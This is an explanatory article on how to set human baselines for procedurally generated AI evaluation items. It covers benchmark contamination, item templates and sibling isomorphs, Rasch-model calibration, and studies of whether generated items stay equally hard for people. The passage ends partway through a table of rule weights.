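# Human Baselines for Procedurally Generated AI Evaluation Tasks

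## What are generated evaluation tasks, and why is it hard to give them a human baseline?

A generated evaluation task is a test question that a computer program writes shortly before someone uses it. Evaluators use these questions to measure how well a language model (an AI system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from very large amounts of text) handles problems that were not in its training data. Most AI tests are instead benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions and answers that researchers publish so that everyone can score their models on the same questions. In either kind of test, a single scored question, puzzle or task is called an *item*.

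If a model solves 70% of a set of logic puzzles, a reader will want to know whether people do better or worse, and which people. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Getting one for a fixed benchmark is simple, if expensive, because researchers can give people the same questions as the model. Generated items change from run to run, so the model may get different questions from the ones people answered. The human results can serve as a baseline for the new questions only if those questions are as hard *for people* as the old ones, or if someone knows how much harder or easier they are.

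### Why evaluators write new items for every run

Developers collect training text mostly from the internet, which also contains published benchmarks. Once a benchmark's answers are in the training data, a high score may reflect recall. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several sources: copies of the benchmark's own files; blog posts and solution write-ups that repeat the questions; later training sets that imitate them; and practitioners who deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard. Filters that look for exact copies can miss paraphrases.

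In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, partly for this reason. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which the model has to fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or specifics of the problem text word for word, for at least some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification number.

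Stronger evidence came in November from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which studied base models, the versions that exist before developers train them to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models produced further questions from the same test set with correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark with their reference solutions, including a typing error in one of them. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. Still, DeepSeek's model lost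 only 1.5 points under the same rule, so contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate scores.

A newly generated question cannot have leaked, at least not in its exact wording. Researchers can check for leaks in a multiple-choice test by hiding one of the wrong options and asking a model to fill it in. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so success suggests that the model memorized it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three frontier models filled in the hidden option much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, a sign that generating new questions helps.

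In a controlled experiment, *CoEval* (2026) simulated a leak by training a model on the items of a fixed test. The model then scored a perfect 1.00 on that test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at 0.845. On fresh items written by an AI system, it scored 0.74 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.81. But the same model without the extra training also did worse on the fresh items, scoring 0.53 against 0.625 on the fixed test. The leak can't explain that drop of about 0.10. The simplest explanation is that the fresh items were harder for the model, and *CoEval* attributes only 0.16 of the trained model's total drop of 0.26 to memorisation. Replacing the items removed the leak but probably changed the difficulty too. The new items could also be harder or easier for people, and nobody would know without testing people again.

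### How a generator works

The method is much older than language models. *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (Hively, Patterson and Page, 1968) proposed building arithmetic tests from "item forms". Each form was a fixed text with variable parts and rules for replacing them, so the rules defined every question the form could produce. *Setting Standards* describes the hope that the rules would also be explicit enough to determine each question's difficulty. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) reports that early researchers rarely managed to account for difficulty because the psychological theories they needed did not exist yet.

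Test makers had a similar problem with leaks. Computerised exams run almost continuously, and a question becomes less secure as more test-takers see it. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites an estimate that a high-stakes exam of 40 questions, given twice a year, needs a stock of at least 2,000 questions. At $1,500 to $2,500 per hand-written question, that stock would cost $3 million to $5 million.

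The easier way is to write a *template*, a fixed item structure with slots that a program fills. (Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, call this an "item model".) Bejar and colleagues made 147 templates from questions for the GRE, an admission exam for graduate schools. One began as a question about a map on which 1 centimetre represents 30 kilometres. Column A is the distance on the map between two cities that are 2,000 kilometres apart, and Column B is 60 centimetres. The test-taker says which quantity is greater, that they are equal, or that there is not enough information to tell. Here Column A is greater, at about 67 centimetres.

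The template turns the particulars into slots:

- The unit on the map is the inch or the centimetre.
- The unit on the ground is the mile or the kilometre.
- The scale number is 30, 60 or 90.
- The real distance is 2,000 or 4,000.
- The program calculates the length in Column B from the two numbers above it.

The program fills the last slot by dividing the real distance by the scale number, dropping the remainder and rounding down to a multiple of ten. In the original question, 2,000 divided by 30 gives 66, which rounds down to 60. With these numbers, the rounding always leaves Column B slightly smaller than Column A, so the program can record "Column A is greater" as the right answer without anyone solving the item. The table shows the original and three items generated from the template, with the map distance worked out.

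| Item | Scale: one unit on the map represents | Real distance | Column A, worked out | Column B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 km | 2,000 km | 66.7 cm | 60 cm | 90% |
| New item 1 | 60 miles | 2,000 miles | 33.3 inches | 30 inches | 90% |
| New item 2 | 90 km | 4,000 km | 44.4 cm | 40 cm | 90% |
| New item 3 | 30 km | 4,000 km | 133.3 cm | 130 cm | 97.5% |

A program called the *generator* fills the templates. It takes settings, such as the permitted range of each number, and a *seed*, which is a number that determines its random choices. The same settings and seed produce the same items, so other researchers can repeat a test exactly. For example, *PuzzlePlex* (2025) uses the seeds 1 to 10 for its single-player puzzles.

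AI evaluators now work in much the same way. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, had leaked. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of its questions into templates. A typical constraint in these templates is that a division must leave no remainder, so that the answer is a whole number. They generated 50 items from each template, for a total of 5,000. *LPDS* (2026) builds on the templates with longer lists of names and objects.

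More elaborate generators discard many of their drafts. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) rejects any puzzle that doesn't have exactly one solution. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about arguments that new evidence can overturn. It writes each item as x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s), where τ is the type of task, ℓ is the level, p and c are two settings for how arguments rank against each other, and s is the seed. Its program first checks that a draft contains the kind of reasoning the task is meant to test. A logic engine then works out the formal facts that the program uses to score the answer.

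Generation is only a partial defence, though, because the template may be familiar even when the item is new. Anyone who had seen a dozen versions of the map question could learn to answer "Column A" without reading it, and a model could pick up the same habit in training. Developers can also train models on generated items. Deveci and colleagues did so openly with a small model, and its success rate on items held back from training rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Some of that gain may be real reasoning skill, but the model had a lot of practice, unlike people who see such a puzzle for the first time.

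### Which changes matter to a person?

All the items that one template can produce at one group of settings form a *family*, and its members are *siblings*. The printed examples of the map item always pair inches with miles and centimetres with kilometres. If the template always does this, the family has 12 siblings, one for each combination of two unit systems, three scale numbers and two distances.

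"Sibling" describes only where an item came from. *Isomorphs* are siblings that match in content and statistical behaviour, so that one can replace another in a test without helping or hurting any test-taker. Bejar and colleagues intended their siblings to be isomorphs, but only test-takers' answers can show whether they succeeded.

A *radical* is a feature of an item that changes its difficulty. An *incidental* is a surface feature that the designer intends to leave the difficulty unchanged. Every slot in the map template is meant to be an incidental. An example of a radical would be giving Column B in metres while the map uses centimetres. Test-takers would then have to convert units before making the comparison, and more of them would probably make mistakes.

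The template's designers meant its substitutions to leave the difficulty unchanged. Changing the units seems not to affect it, since the arithmetic is the same in inches and in centimetres, though someone who grew up with only one system might read the other more slowly. Changing the scale number also seems to make little difference, since multiplying 60 by 30 is about as easy as multiplying 40 by 90.

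The last row of the table is more doubtful. In five of the six combinations of scale and distance, Column B is exactly 90% of Column A, so a rough estimate is enough to tell which is greater. When the scale is 30 and the distance is 4,000, Column B is 97.5% of Column A. A person who estimates 4,000 divided by 30 as "about 130" will get the same value for both columns and may well answer that they are equal. So a change that looks incidental could be a radical for people who estimate but not for people who calculate exactly. The template alone doesn't show how large that effect is.

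### Putting difficulty on a scale

To say how much harder one sibling is than another, psychometricians need a unit. The simplest model that gives them one is the Rasch model, which puts people and items on the same scale:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P, the probability that a person answers an item correctly, depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 50%, so an item's *difficulty* is the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering it correctly. A person whose ability is 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0.

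*Calibration* means estimating the difficulty of an item, or of a whole family, from test-takers' responses. Test makers usually do it by trying out each new item on a sample of people. As Gierl and Lai point out, this is often not feasible when a program has produced thousands. Bejar and colleagues therefore gave each template a single set of values and applied it to every sibling, a shortcut whose accuracy depends on how close the siblings are to being isomorphs. (They used a richer model than Rasch's, with two further numbers for each item. One describes how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and the other allows for lucky guesses, which do happen on a question with four options.)

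### What goes wrong in the comparison

Suppose a group of people, all of ability 1, took some siblings of difficulty 0 and got 73% right. A year later, an evaluator generates new siblings from the same template that happen to have a difficulty of 0.5, and a model gets 68% of them right. By the Rasch formula, the same people would have got 62% of the new siblings right, so the model is 6 points better than they are. Comparing its score with their original 73% would make it look 5 points worse.

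In general, the difference that the evaluator sees has two parts:

model on new items − people on old items = (model on new items − people on new items) + (people on new items − people on old items)

The first bracket is the comparison the evaluator wants. The second is the change in difficulty for people, which does not depend on the model. In the example, the brackets are +6 and −11, which add up to the misleading −5. The evaluator can ignore the second bracket only if the old and new siblings are equally hard for people. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to know the difference in difficulty to correct for it.

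The usual advice avoids the problem by giving people and models the same items. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends testing people on the exact items and wordings that the models get. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report any important differences between the test given to the model and the one given to people. An evaluator who generates new items for each run can't follow the first recommendation without recruiting people again each time. They can follow the second by reporting that the items differed, but they won't know the size of the difference.

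The difficulty labels on generated benchmarks can't replace a human baseline either. Deveci and colleagues say that their fifteen levels represent richer structure, not calibrated difficulty. Choi and colleagues calibrated their levels by adjusting each generator until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the items. When they generated fresh items for a sample of the tasks, 20 of 24 sets stayed within the intended range and the rest missed it by at most 7 percentage points. The calibration held fairly well for a model, but this doesn't show whether people would find the new puzzles as hard as the old ones.

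An evaluator has three options besides testing people on every item. The first is to show, with data from people, that the siblings in a family are equally or almost equally hard, and then reuse the old baseline. If the siblings differ, the evaluator can try to predict each one's difficulty from its features, such as the 97.5% in the map item, and adjust the baseline to match. The third option is to calibrate the family as a whole by estimating its average difficulty and its *within-family spread*, the standard deviation of difficulty among siblings. If people and the model both get random draws from the family, neither has an advantage on average, and the spread indicates how much luck in the draw could still shift a particular comparison.

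## Do items generated from one template stay equally hard for people?

Items generated from one template are usually about equally hard for people, provided that someone who knows the subject wrote the template. But the exceptions can be large, and the studies behind this answer had too few responses per item to detect small or medium-sized differences.

### Templates made from proven exam questions

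Bejar and colleagues, who wrote the map template, worked under favourable conditions. They started from 408 questions that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the maker of the GRE, had released with its practice software. ETS already had a difficulty estimate for each. The team chose questions that the exam software was most likely to use and skipped any that would yield only a few siblings. Experienced test developers then wrote sample siblings, judged their difficulty by eye, and discarded templates whose siblings seemed to vary more than minimally, which left the 147 templates.

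Bejar and colleagues first simulated what would happen if siblings were imperfect isomorphs. Their simulated exam had 28 questions and was adaptive, meaning that the computer chose each question according to the answers so far. Whenever the exam called for a template, the program went through three steps:

1. It drew a "true" difficulty for the new sibling at random, from a distribution centred on the difficulty of the original question.
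2. It used that true difficulty to decide whether the simulated person answered correctly.
3. It updated its estimate of the person's ability as if the sibling had the template's standard difficulty.

The team had no data on how much the difficulty of real siblings varies, so they used the variation in difficulty estimates for GRE questions that ETS had calibrated more than once. The standard deviation across calibrations was 0.15 for one question, and 0.49 and 0.58 for two others. If these were Rasch units, a shift of 0.15 would change a 73% chance of success by about 3 percentage points, and a shift of 0.58 would change it by about 11. Even an unchanged question can get rather different difficulty estimates from different samples of people, so it would be unreasonable to expect closer agreement between siblings.

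With the smallest spread, the ability estimates were almost as precise as with perfect isomorphs. The two larger spreads made them less precise, but no spread made them too high or too low on average. Bejar and colleagues call this fortunate because a longer test can make up for lost precision, while a systematic error is harder to correct.

That reassuring result depends heavily on step 1, however, where the simulation assumed that siblings are, on average, exactly as hard as the original question. If a template's siblings were harder on average, people would score too low on them, and a baseline measured on the original would no longer apply. Checking whether that happens requires data from real test-takers.

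The adaptive test produced usable results for 243 of the 282 paid volunteers, all of whom had taken the GRE within the previous few years. The computer generated between 14 and 21 of each person's 28 questions from templates during the test. The volunteers' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, about as high as the correlation between two sittings of the real exam.

A correlation shows whether two tests rank people in the same order, so it could be just as high if every generated question were harder than its original by the same amount. A human baseline depends on the scores themselves, and the average fell from 718 on the GRE to 693 on the experimental test. Bejar and colleagues suggest that it fell because people tried less hard when nothing was at stake, and because people with unusually high scores tend to do less well the next time.

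That second effect could be large enough to explain the drop. The average for all GRE test-takers was 565, and a correlation of 0.87 would pull a group picked for scoring 718 down to about 698. But these volunteers were recruited through flyers and newspaper advertisements, not picked for their scores. If they were simply a strong group, luck had raised their earlier scores less, so the effect would be smaller. Harder generated questions might also explain some of the drop. However, the team found no pattern among the 71 people who had lost more than 50 points, even in the number of generated questions they had received.

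A second test compared siblings more directly. Its three versions each included one sibling from each of the same 20 templates, in the same order. The team randomly assigned 277 people to the versions, about 92 to each. Templates that were hard in one version were mostly hard in the others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.88. People also spent about the same time on siblings, though they spent much longer on some templates than on others. The average difficulty was −0.65 in one version and −0.52 in the other two. That gap is equivalent to about 3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance differences between the groups. Bejar and colleagues conclude that their siblings were isomorphs to a high degree.

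They do not report how many templates had siblings that differed significantly, and with 92 people per sibling, such a count would miss many real differences. Suppose two siblings are equally hard and people get 75% of each right. Their observed results will still differ by more than 12 percentage points in about 1 in 20 comparisons, so a real difference of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

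*An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* (Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan, 2002) also found very similar difficulties within families of GRE vocabulary questions, even though these look less promising for templates than arithmetic does, since a rarer word makes a harder question. The study covered antonym questions, which ask for a word of opposite meaning, and analogy questions, which ask for a pair of words related in the same way as a given pair. ETS had already used the variants in the real exam.

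Scrams and his co-authors also simulated a test in which the scorer knows only the family's values, not each question's true values, and projected a loss of precision of less than 10%. If precision means statistical information here, adding five questions to a 40-question test would make up for the loss.

So siblings can be close without being perfect isomorphs. *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2005) describes several rough measures of how far they depart from that ideal, and one rigorous statistical test.

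### Templates written by university teachers

Experienced test developers reviewed the templates of Bejar and colleagues. Some university courses also use templates heavily, but the teachers who write them are not testing specialists, so their templates are a better guide to what an AI evaluator might write.

Chen, Zilles and colleagues collected two years of exam results from four engineering courses at a large American university for *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (in *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, 2019). The courses, in electronics, statics, dynamics and solid mechanics, used 378 generators in total. The researchers believed theirs was the largest study of its kind. Students took the exams in a supervised computer room, and each student got freshly generated items. The exams were not adaptive, so which sibling a student got depended only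 on chance.

The students gave 151,621 scored answers to 101,007 different items, or about 1.5 answers per item, which is too few to calibrate each item. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the values of each slot. If a slot holds "left" or "right", for example, they could pool all the siblings with "left" and compare them with all those with "right", whatever the other slots contained.

For slots with fewer than ten possible values, they tested whether the share of correct answers differed between values. For numerical slots with more values, they tested whether the numbers in items students answered correctly had the same distribution as the numbers in items students got wrong. If negative numbers make an item harder, for example, they will be more common in the items students got wrong.

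This came to 2,170 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 108 of them would give a false alarm even if no slot had any effect, so Chen and colleagues used a correction that demands much stronger evidence. Here is what remained:

| Kind of slot | Tests | Significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten values | 1,223 | 17 | 1.39% |
| Ten or more numerical values | 947 | 4 | 0.42% |

The 21 slots belonged to 20 generators, 5.3% of the total. Chen and colleagues conclude that university teachers can usually write generators whose items are equally hard.

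When a slot with few values did affect difficulty, its hardest and easiest values differed by 26 percentage points on average. That figure is probably an overestimate, because only large differences could remain significant after the correction and because it compares the two most extreme values of each slot.

Chen, West and Zilles (2019), in *Predicting the difficulty of automatic item generators on exams*, studied a few hundred generators that students practised on in homework before an exam. On average, the share of correct answers on a generator in the exam was within 5% of the share that the same students had got right in practice. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a baseline, but the figure is an average, and the results for some generators must have changed by more.

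### Why some slots change the difficulty

Slots with few values caused trouble more than three times as often as slots with many. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a slot with two values often switches between two configurations of the problem, such as a force pointing up or down, while a slot with hundreds of values is usually a quantity, such as a voltage or a distance. Their students had calculators, so it made little difference whether a distance was 4.1 or 7.3 metres.

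The statistics may account for part of the contrast. A test that compares whole distributions will detect that negative numbers are harder than positive ones, but it can easily miss a single awkward value among fifty. Still, the individual cases fit the explanation well.

In one of them, students have to find one component of the velocity of a particle moving along a curve. They are given its speed, its path, and whether it is moving left or right. When the direction was "right", 52.4% of students got the item wrong, compared with 80.6% when it was "left". By the Rasch formula, changing that one word raised the difficulty by about 1.3. Many students worked out the number correctly but forgot that a velocity to the left takes a minus sign.

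In another generator's problems, students had to find a point's distance and angle from the origin, given its coordinates x and y. A common way to find the angle is to divide y by x and press the arctangent key on a calculator. This gives the correct angle of 45 degrees for the point (3, 3), but for (−3, 3) it gives −45 degrees instead of 135. The method works only when x is positive, and students made about twice as many mistakes when x was negative.

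Chen and colleagues checked both explanations by going back to the answers and counting the suspected mistake as correct:

| Slot | Value | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after forgiving the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of motion | Right | 52.4% | 50.3% |
| Direction of motion | Left | 80.6% | 53.0% |
| x coordinate | Positive | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| x coordinate | Negative | 32.8% | 20.8% |

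When answers with this mistake are counted as correct, the differences almost disappear. Both templates were unstable because a faulty method gave the right answer for some items and the wrong answer for others, so whether people who used it got credit depended on which item they were given. A third generator, which took the researchers several hours to understand, had the same problem, because an incorrect strategy worked for only part of one slot's range.

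The map item may well be another case, since rough estimation works on most of its siblings but can fail on those where the two columns are nearly equal. To predict whether a template's siblings will be equally hard, the writer therefore has to look at its slots, think of the faulty methods people might use, and check that each method either works on every sibling or fails on every sibling. A teacher who has marked hundreds of exams will find it easier to think of these methods.

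Once someone has found the slot, the repair is usually simple. Chen and colleagues list three repairs: remove an awkward value such as zero, shift the slot's range, or split the generator in two so that each half has a stable difficulty. Splitting the velocity generator would give a "left" family and a "right" family, each with its own baseline. An evaluator can also keep the family whole and account for the slot's effect in the statistical model. A Georgia Tech thesis, *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items*, found that including the effects of incidentals in the model can make estimates of people's ability more accurate, especially when difficulty varies a lot within the family.

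### What "no significant difference" can hide

Chen and colleagues found nothing wrong with 358 of their 378 generators, but this does not prove that those 358 families consist of isomorphs.

A rough calculation shows why. The researchers kept exams separate, which left about 350 answers per generator in each exam. Suppose a slot has two values with 175 answers each, and students get about 75% right overall. After the correction for multiple tests, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the slot had no effect) had to be below roughly 0.0001. Under these assumptions, the success rates for the two values would have to differ by about 18 percentage points, or about one unit on the Rasch scale, for the test to flag the slot even half the time.

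In the earlier example, half a unit was enough to reverse the comparison between people and a model. The test would detect an effect of this size from a two-valued slot only about 4% of the time. The strict correction was reasonable for Chen and colleagues' question of whether teachers' generators are badly uneven, but an evaluator who wants to reuse a human baseline needs to rule out smaller effects.

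They also tested one slot at a time, which they point out can miss combinations. In the map template, the suspicious case needs both a scale of 30 and a distance of 4,000. Only half of the siblings with that scale have that distance, and only a third of the siblings with that distance have that scale. Testing each slot separately would therefore dilute the effect to a half or a third of its size.

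Earlier research suggests that the 358 generators probably have some hidden differences, although nothing above shows that they do. Chen and colleagues cite ten works, including Sinharay and Johnson's *Use of Item Models in a Large-Scale Admissions Test* (2008), for the general finding that siblings vary, but less than items from different templates. Hidden differences do the most harm when either people or models see only a few siblings, and less when both get a random mixture.

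### Items written by a language model

Many newer generators replace the template with a language model, which writes a different question each time the evaluator asks for one on some topic. The instructions to the model are a little like a template, but they fix much less of the question.

Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, tried this for the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA). The IEA runs TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, and the researchers wanted new Polish items for its fourth-grade version. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for items with a stated subject, topic and type of thinking, and gave it zero to five real TIMSS items as examples. In a later stage, they gave pupils a test that mixed generated items with real ones. To see what the model could do alone,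 they removed duplicates and corrected only minor errors such as spelling, without selecting the best items.

Many of the generated items were good, but as a group they did worse than the real ones. The multiple-choice mathematics items were often too easy, and the science items that needed a written answer were often too hard. Some items had low or even negative discrimination. Negative discrimination means that stronger pupils were *less* likely than weaker ones to answer correctly, usually because the question or its answer key is faulty. The researchers did find items with no correct option and others with more than one. Many items were also near-repeats of each other.

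On other measures, the researchers found no difference between the two sets, so the generated items did as well in differential item functioning (an item being harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability) and in how well the wrong options worked.

The prompt from the first stage helps to explain why difficulty could vary so much, because it let the model choose between a multiple-choice item and one with a written answer. One item could offer four options, which let a child guess, while the next asked for an explanation. The writer of a template fixes the format for every item, so there is less reason to expect equal difficulty from items that share a prompt than from items that share a template.

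The results partly reflect the age of the items, which come from the summer of 2024. Current models are much stronger. Reviewing the questions also helps. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), a language model criticised and revised each question over several rounds, and nearly 1,700 students in 91 college classes across the United States took the resulting exams. On average, the questions were only slightly easier than expert-written ones and only slightly better at separating strong students from weak ones.

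The two studies differ in too many ways (age group, language, subjects, model) to show how much of the improvement came from the revision. Matching the average difficulty also doesn't make the items interchangeable, because a set that mixes very easy and very hard questions can have the same average difficulty as one whose questions are all equally hard.

Model-written items are also less suited to a lasting baseline because they are harder to regenerate. A template program with a fixed seed will produce the same items next year. Muszyński and colleagues published their prompts but warn that they can't guarantee the same results, because OpenAI keeps changing its models. An evaluator who reuses a prompt after such a change may draw from a different pool of items without noticing.

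### How far the results apply to AI benchmarks

The most reassuring results come from templates with a long history. ETS had calibrated the GRE questions before Bejar and colleagues turned them into templates, and its staff reviewed the items generated from them. The engineering teachers' items had no such review, but the teachers knew their subject and taught the students who took the exams. Most AI benchmark generators lack this background. Choi and colleagues, for example, calibrated their puzzles on a language model rather than on people.

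The tasks differ too. In the engineering problems, most slots held a quantity, and the method of solution stayed the same. In a generated logic puzzle, a new seed typically changes the clues and how they fit together. That is more like switching from "right" to "left" than like changing a voltage, so difficulty for people may well vary more within puzzle families than within the families in these studies. A template that only replaces names and numbers in a word problem closely resembles the GRE templates, so it is reasonable to expect similar stability, at least if people may use a calculator, since 17 × 23 is harder than 20 × 20 without one.

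How much difficulty varies between siblings also depends on how familiar people are with the type of problem. The engineering students had taken a course on the problems and could practise on generators before the exam. Someone who knows the method can ignore a problem's surface details. People who are new to a type of puzzle, as participants in AI studies often are, may depend more on whether a particular sibling makes the method obvious.

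Evaluators who already collect answers from people can check their own templates with little extra work by saving the value of every slot along with each answer. They should decide in advance which slots they suspect of affecting difficulty, because testing thousands of slots would require a severe statistical correction. For a single slot with two values, about 290 answers for each value give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a Rasch unit at the usual 5% threshold. Those answers can be spread across hundreds of different items from the same template.

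## Can the generator's settings predict how hard an item will be for people?

For very simple tasks, a generator's settings can predict difficulty almost perfectly. For abstract reasoning puzzles, which are closer to what AI evaluators generate, the settings usually account for only 50% to 60% of the variation in difficulty, and probably for less when the generator makes new items. Few AI benchmark developers have checked their settings against results from people.

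Evaluators need these predictions when siblings differ, as they did in the velocity problems, and when models start to solve nearly every item. In the second case, evaluators usually turn up the settings, which creates a new family that no person has tried.

### Starting from a proven item or from a theory

Test designers have two ways of making a template. In the *weak theory* approach, they take an item that has worked well on a real test and vary the details that seem unimportant, hoping the new items will be as hard as the original. Bejar and colleagues made their GRE templates this way. In the *strong theory* approach, designers start from an account of the mental steps people take to solve the task. They use it to work out, before anyone takes the test, which features make each step harder and so should be radicals.

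A copied item's difficulty is known only while its radicals stay the same. If an evaluator adds a step to the problem, the old data don't show how much harder it has become. A good theory of the task would predict the increase, because it covers combinations of features that nobody has tested.

But a strong theory takes a lot of work to develop, and many tasks have no theory at all. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) describes how early researchers often worked from theories of thinking, but the field then moved towards producing large numbers of items efficiently. Some researchers are now trying to combine theory with efficient production. *Automated Generation of Verbal Analogical Reasoning Items*, presented in April 2026, uses a cognitive model to decide which features the items need and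 GPT-4o to help build those features into the items.

### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973, turns a theory of this kind into numbers. It keeps the Rasch formula for the chance of success, but it replaces each item's separate difficulty with a sum:

difficulty = constant + (weight 1 × count 1) + (weight 2 × count 2) + …

Each count is the number of times a feature occurs in the item. The feature's weight is how much difficulty one occurrence adds, and the constant sets the starting point of the scale.

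Suppose a program generates puzzles about who sits where at a table. Solvers have to combine several clues, some of them negative, such as "Anna is not next to Ben". Suppose also that people's answers give a constant of −2, a weight of 0.5 for each clue, and an extra 0.3 for each negative clue. The last column shows the chance of success for a person whose ability is 1.

| Clues | Negative clues | Sum | Difficulty | Chance of success |
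|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 + 1.5 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 2 | −2 + 1.5 + 0.6 | 0.1 | 71% |
| 5 | 0 | −2 + 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 2 | −2 + 2.5 + 0.6 | 1.1 | 48% |

The first three rows are enough to predict the fourth, so an evaluator who had tested people only on those three kinds of puzzle could generate the fourth kind and set its baseline at 48% without recruiting more people.

That prediction is correct only if the effects are additive. They might not be, because someone who can easily keep three clues in mind may lose track of five, and negative clues could then add much more difficulty than they do in a short puzzle. The evaluator can add a weight for the combination, but estimating it requires testing people on puzzles that have both features.

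Software looks for the weights that make people's observed right and wrong answers most likely. Researchers then compare the predicted difficulties with those from calibrating every item separately. The square of the correlation between the two is the share of the variation in difficulty that the features explain.

### The easy case: repeating digits

In a digit span test, people see or hear a series of digits and repeat it. The US Navy tested recruits on computer-generated series, and *Real-Time Generative Adaptive Digit Span Testing* reports a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between the length of a series and its difficulty, which means length alone explained 96% to 98% of the variation in difficulty.

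*Generative Adaptive Testing with Digit Span Items* reports on 531 recruits in San Diego who each took 36 generated items. Each extra digit in a series made it harder by about the same amount, so a tester can work out the difficulty of a new series by counting its digits.

Digit span is unusually well suited to prediction because it has one obvious radical and leaves little room for clever shortcuts or misleading answer options. The first of the two papers advises researchers to start with elementary tasks like this one and build up to complex ones.

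### Harder to predict: figure puzzles

Matrix puzzles, which are common in intelligence tests, show a grid of figures with one missing. In one example from Embretson's *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, an X gets thicker across the rows and bolder down the columns, and each of three outer shapes appears once in every row and column. The test-taker has to find all three rules to work out the missing figure.

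Embretson based her predictions on a theory by Carpenter, Just and Shell, who used eye tracking, experiments and a computer simulation to study how people solve these puzzles. They concluded that puzzles are harder when they have more rules to hold in working memory and when those rules are more abstract. Embretson added three features that make the figures harder to perceive: overlapping objects, merged objects and distorted shapes.

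Existing tests are poorly suited to estimating the weights of these features. Published matrix puzzles with overlapping figures also tend to have more rules, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes a puzzle difficult. A generator solves this problem because it can produce every combination, such as many rules without overlap and few rules with it. AI evaluators have the same advantage if they vary their settings independently.

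Blum and Holling (2018) tested a related kind of puzzle in *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package*. Their program draws a figure A that changes into B, and the test-taker must apply the same change to C. The figure consists of a main shape, a trapezium and a dot. The program can use nine rules, such as reflecting the main shape, removing a line or moving the dot. They gave 23 generated items online to 307 people, about half of them from Germany.

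The predicted difficulties correlated at 0.68 to 0.74 with the difficulties from separate calibration, depending on the version of the model. Blum and Holling compare this with earlier correlations of 0.71 for 25 matrix puzzles, 0.77 for Embretson's 36 abstract reasoning puzzles, and 0.94 for 200 mental rotation items.

The table below shows what these correlations mean for a baseline, assuming that item difficulties have a standard deviation of one Rasch unit. It gives the range in which about two-thirds of items would fall if the features predicted a 50% success rate for them. Where there are two correlations, the range uses the lower one.

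| Task | Correlation | Variation explained | Typical range for a predicted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 0.98–0.99 | 96–98% | 45–55% |
| Mental rotation | 0.94 | 88% | 42–58% |
| Abstract reasoning (Embretson) | 0.77 | 59% | 35–65% |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.71 | 50% | 33–67% |
| Figural analogies (Blum and Holling) | 0.68–0.74 | 46–55% | 32–68% |

The result for figural analogies is probably too optimistic. The model had up to nine weights to fit the difficulties of only 23 items, so it will have fit some of the noise. Blum and Holling report an adjusted share of up to 53%, but their adjustment treats the whole prediction as a single variable. A rough correction that counts every weight lowers the share to between 20% and 30%. A better estimate would need more items, since testing more people on the same 23 would not help much.

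A more worrying result came from comparing this sample with an earlier one, in which 422 students had solved 27 similar items on paper. If the weights belong to the task, they should be about the same in both samples:

| Rule | Weight in the earlier sample | Weight in the later sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect the main shape | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Remove a line | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Move the dot | 0.30 | 0.36 |
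| Rotate the main shape, short clockwise | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Rotate the main shape, short anticlockwise | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Rotate the main shape, long clockwise | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Rotate the trapezium, short clockwise | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| Rotate the trapezium, short anticlockwise | 1.40 | −0.26 |
| Rotate the trapezium, long clockwise | 1.61 | 0.11 |

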